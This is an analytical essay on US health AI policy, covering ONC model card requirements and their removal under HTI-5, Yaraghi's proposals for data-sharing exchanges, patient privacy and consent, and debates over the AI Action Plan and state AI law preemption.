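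The clinic could catch this mistake before using the tool by reading a model card that describes the training data and intended patients. An audit is slower, because if 2 percent of adolescents became dependent, an auditor would need to follow about 6,900 of them, possibly for years, to find 138 cases. An audit can also be wrong about the tool, because a doctor who sees a high score may prescribe a different painkiller. If the patient then never becomes dependent, the auditor will count a useful warning as a false alarm. Audits are more useful for problems that developers can't predict when they write a model card, such as a change in how a hospital records its data.

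ONC seems poorly placed to do this work. It is a small office, and outside organizations do most of the testing and certification. It does not hold the patient records that an audit would need. Congress required certified developers to test how well their products exchange data in real use, so ONC might need a new law before it could audit medical accuracy. Its main penalty, withdrawing certification, is also a bad fit. Withdrawing an EHR's certification because of one faulty alert could cost the hospitals that use it Medicare money. ONC also could not use this penalty against a startup that sells its tool directly to hospitals and has no certification to lose. That gap weakens the second and third proposals too.

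An agency can do more to check developers when they work for it, as they do for CMS in WISeR. In this six-state Medicare pilot, companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic describes records of the pilot that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, CMS sent compliance demands to four of the six companies. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, which raised the figure to 84 percent.

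### HTI-5 and the end of the model card

ONC proposed HTI-5 in December 2025. The law firm Nelson Mullins' *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI-Interoperability (HTI-5)* (2025) ranked it among the most consequential changes to federal health IT policy in years. The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification program's 60 criteria and revised seven, including the one containing the model card requirement. ONC said it had "no publicly available evidence" that the requirement had improved patient care, for example by leading hospitals to drop deficient algorithms (Healthcare Dive, 2025). It also argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards, that technology companies outside the program faced no such rule, and that removing the requirement would encourage innovation.

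The lack of evidence is a weak argument because the requirement had been in force for less than a year. The point about clinicians is stronger, but some commenters replied that the cards are mainly for the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. The complaint about unequal treatment of companies inside and outside the program could justify extending the rule just as well as ending it, though ONC can't extend it to companies that don't seek certification.

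The California Department of Justice opposed the change partly because of its inquiry into hospitals' use of algorithms. Many hospitals said they had little insight into how their tools worked and relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were unbiased. The inquiry shows that hospitals lacked this information, but it began in 2022, before HTI-1, so it doesn't show that model cards fixed the problem. The department also warned that without the cards, hospitals would find it harder to comply with the federal rule against discriminatory decision tools.

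Most of the public comments on the model card opposed removing it, according to Nonalgorithmic. The final rule still removes the model card and risk management requirements completely, though ONC retreated on other parts of the proposal. It removes 14 criteria instead of 34, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that ONC put off its changes to the rules against blocking data sharing. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, gives projected savings of $1.55 billion for the whole rule, so the cost of the model cards can't be determined from that figure. The EHR Association (2026), which represents software developers, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations but did not mention model cards.

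ONC's final explanation was that the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule should address the safety of algorithms. But many of the tools inside an EHR are not subject to FDA review, and the nondiscrimination rule does not require a tool to be accurate. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 source attributes into their purchase contracts and to monitor the tools themselves. Both will be harder for small rural hospitals. NRHA, the rural health association, says its members had already invested significantly to comply with HTI-1.

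## Shared data, innovation and the response to the AI Action Plan

A small hospital without the staff to check an AI tool usually also lacks the data to build one. In his January 2024 Brookings commentary, Yaraghi calls the possible effect of this on competition perhaps one of the most pressing concerns about medical AI.

Yaraghi argues that AI needs large amounts of good, varied data. Big health systems hold the most records because they treat the most patients. If those records give them better AI, their market position may get stronger and the cost of care may rise, while small independent providers fall behind and underserved communities get worse care. Yaraghi doesn't explain why a stronger market position would raise costs, but the usual reason is that an insurer can't easily leave a dominant hospital out of its network, so the hospital can charge more.

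Large health systems have their biggest data advantage in rare diseases, where Yaraghi thought AI was weakest. If a condition affects one person in 100,000, a clinic with 5,000 patients has about a 5 percent chance of having even one case, while a health system with 2 million patients should have about 20. High blood pressure is so common that even the clinic probably has more than a thousand cases.

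The first step of the argument has become less convincing for some kinds of AI since 2024. The Nairobi clinics used a general-purpose model that a doctor in solo practice can rent as easily as a large hospital can. The argument is more convincing for predictive tools, such as those estimating which patients will return to the hospital, because these tools are trained directly on patient records.

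Yaraghi's argument also leaves out established EHR vendors, which, like hospitals, have power over medical data. SMART Health IT's *Comments on CMS/ASTP/ONC Request for Information on the Health Technology Ecosystem* accuses these vendors of influencing certification requirements and standards in ways that keep out newcomers. SMART has a stake in the matter, since it develops open standards for medical apps.

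### Exchanges as AI providers

As a remedy, Yaraghi proposes that HIEs pool many providers' records so that AI can learn from all of them, and then offer AI to their members as a shared service. A three-doctor clinic could then use the same tool as a nearby hospital.

Part of this already exists in New York. Healthix, an exchange that covers New York City and Long Island, has records on more than 21 million patients from over 9,000 facilities. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Healthix CEO Todd Rogow on Rollout of AI Query Tool*, Healthix is giving its members an AI assistant from the software company InterSystems. A doctor can ask for a summary of a patient's last two emergency visits and get one in five to ten seconds. In a usability study, 84 percent of users wanted to see the source data behind the answers.

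Healthix provides the shared service, but its chief executive described a tool that searches and summarizes records, not one that learned from them. Clinicians also have to open the exchange's portal to use it, because Healthix hasn't yet managed to put it into the app that shows exchange data inside their EHR.

Organizations other than HIEs could do the same job. OCHIN's *AI in Safety Net Facilities* describes a network that serves more than 300 independent organizations in 44 states and uses real-world data to test and refine AI tools. Yaraghi has consulted for several HIEs, so he knows them well but may be inclined to give them a large role.

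The strongest objection to the remedy comes from Yaraghi's own earlier work. In *How to Make Health Information Exchange Platforms Sustainable*, Yaraghi (2015) argued that providers would not share records even if their EHR systems worked together perfectly, because they had economic reasons not to. A hospital whose private records give it an advantage in AI has another reason not to share them.

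In 2015, Yaraghi proposed paying providers to share data. Exchanges would sell analysis to drug companies and insurers, sell real-time data services to providers, and pass some of the resulting savings on to participating providers. The exchanges would need no government support. In Brookings' *To advance health information exchange, we need a health IT consortium*, Yaraghi also urged Congress to let providers and EHR vendors charge for exchanging data. The 2024 commentary asks industry leaders, regulators and health care consortia to open up access to data, but it doesn't explain why a large hospital would agree. Adding the 2015 incentives would strengthen it.

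Those incentives have not made most exchanges self-supporting. In 2023, 34 percent of the exchanges that answered a national survey said revenue from participants covered their operating costs, according to ONC's *National survey reveals new insights on health information organizations*. The figure was 35 percent in the 2025 survey, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* (2026). David Kendrick, an adviser to the exchanges' trade group, objected to a pessimistic reading of such figures, pointing out that the exchanges that cover their costs this way do so without Medicaid money or grants, and that the number of exchanges has fallen because of mergers.

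That is a fair answer to the claim that exchanges are dying. But an exchange that barely covers its costs, or needs grants to do so, will struggle to pay for training and monitoring AI. NC HIEA, which runs North Carolina's exchange, gives the national average cost of a statewide exchange as $4.97 per resident, or about $1.7 billion a year if every state had one. Yaraghi's 2015 article cites an estimate that full use of exchanges would save over $77 billion a year. A tenth of that would easily cover the cost, but much of the saving goes to insurers and patients, who don't necessarily pay the exchange. Federal money makes up most of the North Carolina exchange's budget this year.

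A federal rural health program will bring some new money. Network for Public Health Law's *Opportunities and Legal Considerations for Data Modernization* describes states' plans for the program, including a California center that would help rural providers upgrade their EHRs and data-exchange connections.

The exchanges' technical capacity is mixed. Of the 67 that connect to a public health agency, 45 percent offer the agency help with analysis or data quality, according to ONC, and that work is far less demanding than building a diagnostic model. But two-thirds of exchanges in the 2025 survey capture data on food, housing and transportation, which are among the social factors that Yaraghi said predictive models lacked.

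### Privacy and consent

In June 2024, Yaraghi and colleagues proposed a different way to pool data, a "real-world data marketplace" to which organizations outside health care would also contribute. Their examples are Databricks and Snowflake, whose cloud software lets companies store, analyze and share data. The marketplace would produce a large de-identified dataset that developers could use to build tools faster and look for bias. An exchange has to keep patients' identities so that a doctor can find the right record.

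Removing names does not make data anonymous. An average American ZIP code has about 10,000 residents, and there are roughly 58,000 combinations of sex and birth date over 80 years, so ZIP code, sex and birth date are enough to single out most people. One of HIPAA's methods for de-identifying records therefore reduces the birth date to a year and the ZIP code to three digits, which leaves a typical person in a group of about 2,000. Ten more yes-or-no facts, each true of half the population and unrelated to the others, would shrink that group to about two.

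The marketplace would add many facts of this kind. Their variety would make the data useful for AI but would also make patients easier to identify, and Yaraghi and colleagues don't say how they would prevent patients from being identified. One option is to let developers run their models on a secure computer that holds the data, without letting them copy it.

A larger pool of records would be a more tempting target for improper access, and exchange networks already have trouble controlling who looks at records. Sixty-three providers wrote to the Sequoia Project in January 2026 about two national frameworks for sharing records, TEFCA and Carequality, and complained of a "clear pattern" of organizations improperly accessing records, according to Awesome Capital's *63 healthcare providers call for stronger safeguards in national data exchange frameworks* (2026).

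Patients who don't trust the system may also hold back information. KFF Health News' *As the Trump Administration and States Push Health Data Sharing* mentions reports that health agencies have shared patient data with deportation officials. Immigrants who have heard this might avoid clinics or leave questions unanswered, and the pooled records used to train AI would then contain less information about them.

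Yaraghi (2024) asks providers to tell patients what part AI plays in their care, how their data will be used, and what privacy they give up by agreeing. He rightly stresses data from wearables and smart devices, because HIPAA protects a heart rate reading in a hospital's records but often not the same reading in a fitness app. Lopez (2025), in *Assessing privacy risks in the White House's private health tracking system*, warns that a federal plan to combine medical records with data from such apps could increase surveillance of people's health.

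Telling a patient that a chatbot will take his or her history is fairly simple, but getting consent to train a model on millions of old records is harder, because many of the patients have moved, died or changed doctors. If the data include only those who reply, they may no longer represent everyone. OECD's *We have a lot of valuable health data* (2025) treats informed consent as a key requirement for clinical research in which patients take part directly, but says the right safeguards depend on how an organization collects and uses the data.

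Yaraghi doesn't say whether a patient could refuse to let a record train AI and still receive care. MedCity News' *Artificial Intelligence Coverage* reported in November 2026 that several lawsuits against health systems raise related issues of consent and privacy over recorded conversations with patients.

### What Yaraghi likes in the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan has 90 policy recommendations, according to Crowell & Moring, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2025) notes that the plan seldom mentions health care. When it does, the plan lists medicine among the sectors that have been especially slow to adopt AI. It attributes this to distrust, complicated regulation, and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk, and calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry.

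In the Brookings collection on the plan, Yaraghi calls it a forward-looking strategy that "gets many things right" and praises four parts of it:

- **Open-source models.** Anyone can download and adapt these. Yaraghi doesn't connect them to the data argument of 2024, but they could help with it, since a small provider could start from a free model. A hospital can also run one on its own computers without sending records to an outside company.
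- **Regulatory sandboxes.** In a sandbox, a regulator relaxes some rules for a limited time so that companies can test a product under supervision, as Utah did for AI prescriptions. The plan wants the FDA and other agencies to help set these up around the country, and companies that use them would have to share their data and results openly.
- **Secure access to government data.** Becker's Hospital Review's *White House unveils AI strategy with healthcare focus* says a new portal would offer developers non-sensitive datasets related to health. This would not replace the pooled patient records that Yaraghi wanted in 2024, which are very sensitive.
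- **AI that augments workers.** Yaraghi approves of the plan's emphasis on helping people do their jobs instead of replacing them.

Yaraghi expects the first three to speed up work on new drugs, diagnosis and personalized medicine.

### What Yaraghi finds missing

Yaraghi wanted the plan to cover in more detail how to make AI work with existing health software, and suggests building on the FHIR data standard. FHIR divides a medical record into standard pieces, such as a prescription or a lab result, and gives programs a common way to request them over the internet. For example, a sepsis tool might need a patient's latest blood lactate level, which helps doctors judge how severe sepsis is. The tool sends the EHR the patient's identifier and the code for lactate, and the EHR returns the number, the unit and the time. The developer can use the same request at a hospital with a different EHR.

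This fails if the second hospital's lab uses its own code for lactate. About half of the exchanges in the 2025 survey had to translate at least some lab results into standard codes, and few reported much use of FHIR. Kendrick said most hospitals and clinics were not ready for FHIR, even where their vendors claimed to be ready. Federal policy has since moved toward Yaraghi's position on this point. In the final version of HTI-5, issued in October 2026, ONC plans to build future certification around FHIR.

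Yaraghi also asks for privacy protections "like those in" HIPAA. This could mean applying HIPAA more firmly to AI or writing similar rules for companies that HIPAA doesn't cover. Writing new rules would do more, because apps now hold so much health data. Health AI executives who welcomed the plan noticed other gaps, including patient consent and the role of health regulators, according to MedCity News (2025). Yaraghi's comment mentions neither, though consent was one of the main recommendations in January 2024.

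The third omission is the principle of keeping a human in the loop, which means that a person reviews an AI system's output before it takes effect. Yaraghi calls this principle essential for keeping clinicians central to care. The comment doesn't specify which outputs need review or how closely clinicians should check them.

Those details determine how much protection a patient gets. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter recalls that Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor who studied AI liability, asked whether it is fair to make a physician the human in the loop when the AI "was right the last 20 times". Such a run is weaker evidence than it seems, because a tool that is wrong 10 percent of the time will produce one about one time in eight. Reviewers can also make mistakes by following a biased model, as the study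 of 457 clinicians found.

Review therefore works best when the clinician forms an opinion before seeing the AI's, or at least has the time and information to disagree. That takes some of the time the AI was supposed to save. It is worth the time for chemotherapy, but probably not for an acne cream once a tool has a good record. Yaraghi's own test of repetition and risk would be a sensible way to decide how much review each task needs, though the 2025 comment doesn't mention it.

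Yaraghi writes that if the government fills these gaps, the country could have AI systems by 2030 that share data smoothly, protect privacy and support decisions in real time. Clinicians would make fewer errors, do less paperwork and have tools they could interpret. Yaraghi gives no probability for this outcome. AI itself has improved quickly enough to make the date plausible, but the slow spread of FHIR and the weak finances of the exchanges make seamless data sharing by 2030 much less likely.

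### Trying first or testing first

Ivan Lopez, a technology ethics and policy fellow at Stanford, reaches a different conclusion in the same collection, warning that the "try-first" approach is wrong for medicine. Lopez cites a systematic review in which only 5 percent of studies of large language models used data from real patient care. A model that does well on exam questions can still fail on a doctor's hurried, incomplete notes.

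Lopez also doubts that the plan's national "testbeds" would be enough, because the patients in a shared dataset seldom resemble those of any particular hospital. Lopez wants studies that follow patients forward in time, and support so that poorer health systems can run them on their own data. The mismatch is a problem for Yaraghi's pooled records too, since a model trained on all of an exchange's patients may do badly at one of its clinics. But an exchange could help solve it by comparing a tool's results across its members, which a single clinic can't do.

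Sandboxes could provide some of the evidence Lopez wants if they measure what happens to patients, but they are small and can miss rare harms. If a tool seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, a test on 250 patients would have a 78 percent chance of harming nobody. A test would need about 3,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case, and someone would still have to recognize that the AI had caused it.

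Lopez concludes that fast-tracking AI into clinical care "will cause more harm than good" until rigorous evaluation is the default. That goes further than the evidence, because the 5 percent figure shows that researchers had tested few models on real care, not that the models were harmful. Waiting also harms patients whose doctors miss a diagnosis that AI would have caught. Lopez's call for evaluation is more convincing. Yaraghi doesn't ask for any in the comment, and without it nobody could tell whether the breakthroughs Yaraghi hopes for had arrived.

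### Audits in 2024, sandboxes in 2025

A year before the comment, Yaraghi and colleagues asked ONC to make developers explain their algorithms and to audit AI tools after deployment. The comment leaves out audits, mandatory disclosure and fairness, and it is favorable toward a plan intended to remove regulations. Yaraghi has not explained the difference, so any explanation is interpretation.

The two texts don't contradict each other. A regulator can let a company test a tool in a sandbox and still audit it afterwards, and the comment calls for accountability and interpretable tools. It says that the plan "embraces deregulation" but doesn't list deregulation itself among the things the plan gets right. It is also only three paragraphs long. The 2024 mandates may partly reflect the views of Azizi Seixas and Ferdinand Zizi, who coauthored the article proposing them with Yaraghi. In his solo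 commentary of January 2024, Yaraghi asked for transparency but didn't propose federal audits.

This is most likely a difference in emphasis that the short format made larger, but the format doesn't explain everything. Yaraghi had room to name three gaps and chose data standards, privacy and human review over audits, which is modest evidence that Yaraghi cared less about audits by then.

The plan is also in some practical tension with Yaraghi's earlier support for HTI-1, which he and colleagues had praised as a "pivotal first step". Crowell & Moring report that the plan tells federal agencies to find and revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and HTI-1 was an obvious candidate. ONC proposed to cut the rule's AI requirements five months later and finalized the cut in October 2026. The comment doesn't ask the administration to keep them. Some experts would welcome a combination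 of shared data and fewer requirements. The National Academy of Medicine's *Toward a National Health Digital and Data Architecture* suggests that regulators concentrate on a few data-sharing tools, including ones based on FHIR, and begin to phase out certification requirements unrelated to interoperability.

### State AI laws

The Action Plan also proposed to limit federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws. On December 11, 2025, President Trump went further with an executive order against such laws. It relies on preemption, the doctrine that federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Congress had twice dropped preemption provisions from bills that year. The order can't repeal state laws by itself, so its effect depends on what agencies, courts and Congress do.

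Medicine has a lot at stake because federal agencies review only a fraction of the AI that affects patients' care, as Shachar, Blumenthal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence*. States have begun to fill the gap. If they had to stop while the FDA and ONC were also cutting back, some tools would face little oversight beyond the hospital's own and the threat of a lawsuit. But a small developer may not be able to afford to follow 50 sets of rules.

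In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to leave regulation to existing agencies rather than create a new one. In health care, that would mean the FDA, CMS and the other agencies that already share responsibility for regulating AI. Congress had not acted by April 14, 2026, and state laws remained in force, according to National Law Review's *National AI Legislative Framework Announced* (2026).

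Yaraghi has no known published comment on the order or the framework, and has no entry in Brookings' 2023 and 2024 collections on President Biden's AI order. His preference for national data standards doesn't show what he thinks of the order or the framework, because someone could want every hospital to use FHIR and still want California to regulate chatbots.
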